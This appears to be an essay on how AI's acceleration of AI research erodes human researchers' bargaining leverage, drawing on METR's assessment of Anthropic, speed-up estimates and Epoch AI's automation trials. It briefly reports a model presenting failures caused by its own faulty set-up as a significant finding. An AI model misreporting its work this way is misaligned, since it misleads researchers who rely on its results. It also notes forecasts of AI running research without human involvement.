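AI complements researchers when it makes their work more valuable, and replaces them when the company can use it instead. If AI can write the code for ten experiments in the time one used to take, a researcher's choice of experiments matters more. The same system may replace a junior colleague whose main job was writing that code.

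Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated how much AI coding tools had helped researchers at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives:

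increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This result changes little if coding and other research work are closer complements or closer substitutes than the formula assumes, but how researchers spend their time changes a lot. In Kwa's model, they would now spend about 17% of their time on code if the two were fairly strong complements, and about 83% if they were close substitutes. They would have more leverage in the first case because they would spend most of their time on work AI was not doing for them.

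Kwa's estimate could be too high. AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same job, and a rough correction for this lowers the increase to about 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

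### A worked example

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with each step following the last. AI learns to do 80 days of the work ten times faster. People still do the other 20, which consist of choosing ideas and judging results. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days:

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

Human work now takes 20 of the project's 28 days, or about 71% of the elapsed time, up from 20 of 100 days. If the people who do it stop for ten days, the project still finishes ten days late, but that delay now adds 36% to its length instead of 10%.

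Faster research changes the bargain in the hypothetical case of the weapons team, whose employer lost 10 units for each month of delay and needed 12 months to replace the team. If research goes 3.6 times faster and the employer values the progress proportionally, it loses about 36 units for each month of delay.

| Stage | Loss per month | Replacement time | Largest demand worth granting |
|---|---|---|---|
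| Before automation | 10 | 12 months | 120 |
| AI does 80% of the work | 36 | 12 months | About 430 |
| AI helps newcomers learn the rest | 36 | 3 months | About 110 |
| AI can almost do the rest | 36 | 1 month | 36 |

The team's leverage more than triples, then falls below where it started once the employer can replace the team in less than about 3.4 months.

AI can weaken the remaining staff's leverage without matching their performance. If it needed 40 days to do their 20 days of work, the company could finish the project without them in 48 days. That is much slower than the 28 days it would take with them, but still twice as fast as before automation. A company in a close race might pay a lot to avoid the delay, but losing the staff would no longer halt the project completely.

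The example assumes that the company can't speed up the human part by hiring, and that people don't need extra time to check what AI produces. Its least realistic assumption is unlimited computing power. Suppose 40 of the 80 days were spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. AI could then shorten only the other 40 days, to 4, and the project would take 20 + 40 + 4 = 64 days. The speed-up would be only about 1.6 times, and people would account for 31% of the elapsed time. The company might then gain more from buying chips than from keeping its staff happy.

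Researchers' leverage also depends on who does the last 20 days of work. If every researcher does a little of the choosing and judging, the company still needs most of them. If 50 senior people do all of it, they gain leverage while hundreds of their colleagues lose it. The company might then hire fewer juniors, so fewer people would be learning to replace the 50.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

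The most detailed outside evidence of how much AI has sped up work at a frontier company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

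METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

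Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

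The shape of the trend is also debatable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, suggests that the scores fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump may not happen again, so on this reading Anthropic is still speeding up, but by less than METR's headline figure implies.

Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a believable reason. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. I trust METR's estimate more than a company's own account, but less than a result that others could reproduce.

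### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly automation rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

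In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that risk report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while conceding privately that it might have exceeded that factor. Its employees therefore can't rely on the company's public statements to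 learn how close they are to losing their leverage.

### How much faster people work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because they also need computing power to train models and test ideas. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

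Earlier estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. Models have improved since then, but the estimates also differ because they measure different things. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 covers only the help from coding tools, while Cotra's works backwards from METR's headline result and is subject to the same uncertainty.

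Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier staff survey and suggested that a third party should run such surveys. METR (2026) had also found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small.

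A researcher who does ten times as much work with AI doesn't automatically have ten times as much leverage. The company keeps its AI systems when the researcher leaves and can give them to a successor, so it loses only what the successor can't do with the same tools.

AI research tools are improving quickly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one narrow task, and it did not compare working with AI to working without it. But if the result holds for similar work, each new model lets a researcher's replacement catch up sooner on well-defined engineering.

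### Judgement and open-ended research

AI does much worse at some of the work that surrounds the engineering. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

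The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected a problem with the set-up.

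Newer models also fell short in November, when Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. But Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because AI could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

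Epoch AI's staff study the AI industry and do not train frontier models, so these tasks are only a rough guide to work inside Anthropic. Anthropic also has stronger internal models and can spend far more computing power on them. Even so, the tests are compatible with METR's assessment, which measured progress on well-specified tasks. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in April, saying the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". A company in this position resembles the worked example, where AI does most of the work quickly and people choose what to do and decide whether to believe the results.

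Researchers had expected roughly this sequence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), published in March, reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Seventeen described AI first helping people program and then becoming more autonomous. The study divides this path into three stages, in which AI first speeds people up, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck at the last stage and that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

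The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the study recruited many of them because they had already written or thought about self-improving AI. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how automation might proceed than of how many researchers expect it. People at frontier companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were, perhaps because they had seen more or because their employers depend on it.

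Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. That would make it harder for researchers to leave, because those who moved to a university or a start-up would lose access to the systems that had made them productive.

### How AI systems codify judgement

A weapons designer could decline to write a textbook, but AI researchers create a record as they work. Their code shows how they decided to build and train a model. Their experiment logs include failures, which researchers seldom publish, and knowing about these can save a successor months. When researchers work through AI agents, their instructions and corrections also show which results they rejected and what they asked for instead.

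A company can use such records to train its next model. The model might then learn to predict which experiment a senior researcher would choose, even if the researcher cannot explain the choice. This goes further than a manual, which a newcomer has to understand and then practise applying. Thousands of copies of a trained model can immediately apply what it has learned. The company keeps the records and the model when the researcher leaves.

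Some judgement is still hard to capture this way. A log records that someone stopped an experiment but may not record why. Examples also don't always convey taste. When Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a new design, the model's chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was clean.

Training works best where a computer can score the result. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that this makes capabilities research easier to automate than alignment research. A program can check whether a model solved a coding problem, but there is no agreed way to score whether it is honest when nobody is watching. If Lermen is right, alignment researchers will stay hard to replace for longer than capabilities researchers. This gives them leverage only if their company thinks it can't go ahead without their work.

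AI also produces far more material than people can read. Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. People who know which results to distrust might therefore become more valuable. But a company could use AI to summarise this material, and staff who rely on the summaries may gradually lose the skill to judge the work themselves.

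Automation could also undermine the "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have discussed. According to Lovely, the strikers would keep making minor updates to Gemini so that managers didn't notice. But managers who can give the same problem to an AI system can check what a researcher could have achieved, and may get the withheld improvement anyway.

### How the leverage might decline

| Scenario | Effect on researchers' leverage | Signs to look for |
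|---|---|---|
| People remain the bottleneck | A small senior group gains while many others lose | Pay rises for experienced researchers while companies hire fewer juniors |
| AI takes over one task after another | It declines over several years | AI passes tests of open-ended research, and departures cause shorter delays |
| AI soon runs research by itself | It collapses within months | AI systems choose research directions, and companies keep them for internal use |
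| Computing power becomes the limit | It falls even if AI can't do the remaining work | Staff wait longer for chips, and progress stops accelerating as AI coding improves |
| The law requires human approval | A few people keep it after AI could do their jobs | Legislators require named people to approve AI-run research |

In the last scenario, staff would have a role like that of the weapons laboratory directors who certified the stockpile. The staff would have little leverage if the company could replace them with more agreeable people.

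The evidence from late 2026 fits the first scenario best, but a company could move from there to the third quite quickly. Anthropic says its agents already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It calls the possible next stage, in which AI could build and train its successors, "closing the loop". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

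Pachocki and Clark have companies to promote, and Todd's extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Epoch AI's results give reason to doubt that assumption. But METR's findings make the forecasts harder to dismiss than they were a year ago. If Todd is right, researchers who want to bargain collectively have only months to organise.

Researchers may not get a clear warning that they are losing leverage. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Some of the best evidence is inside the companies, where managers can see it before most outsiders do. The most useful sign for a researcher may be how quickly the team recovers when a colleague leaves. If recovery used to take six months and now takes two weeks,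 a threat to quit has lost most of its force, even if AI still can't do the whole job.
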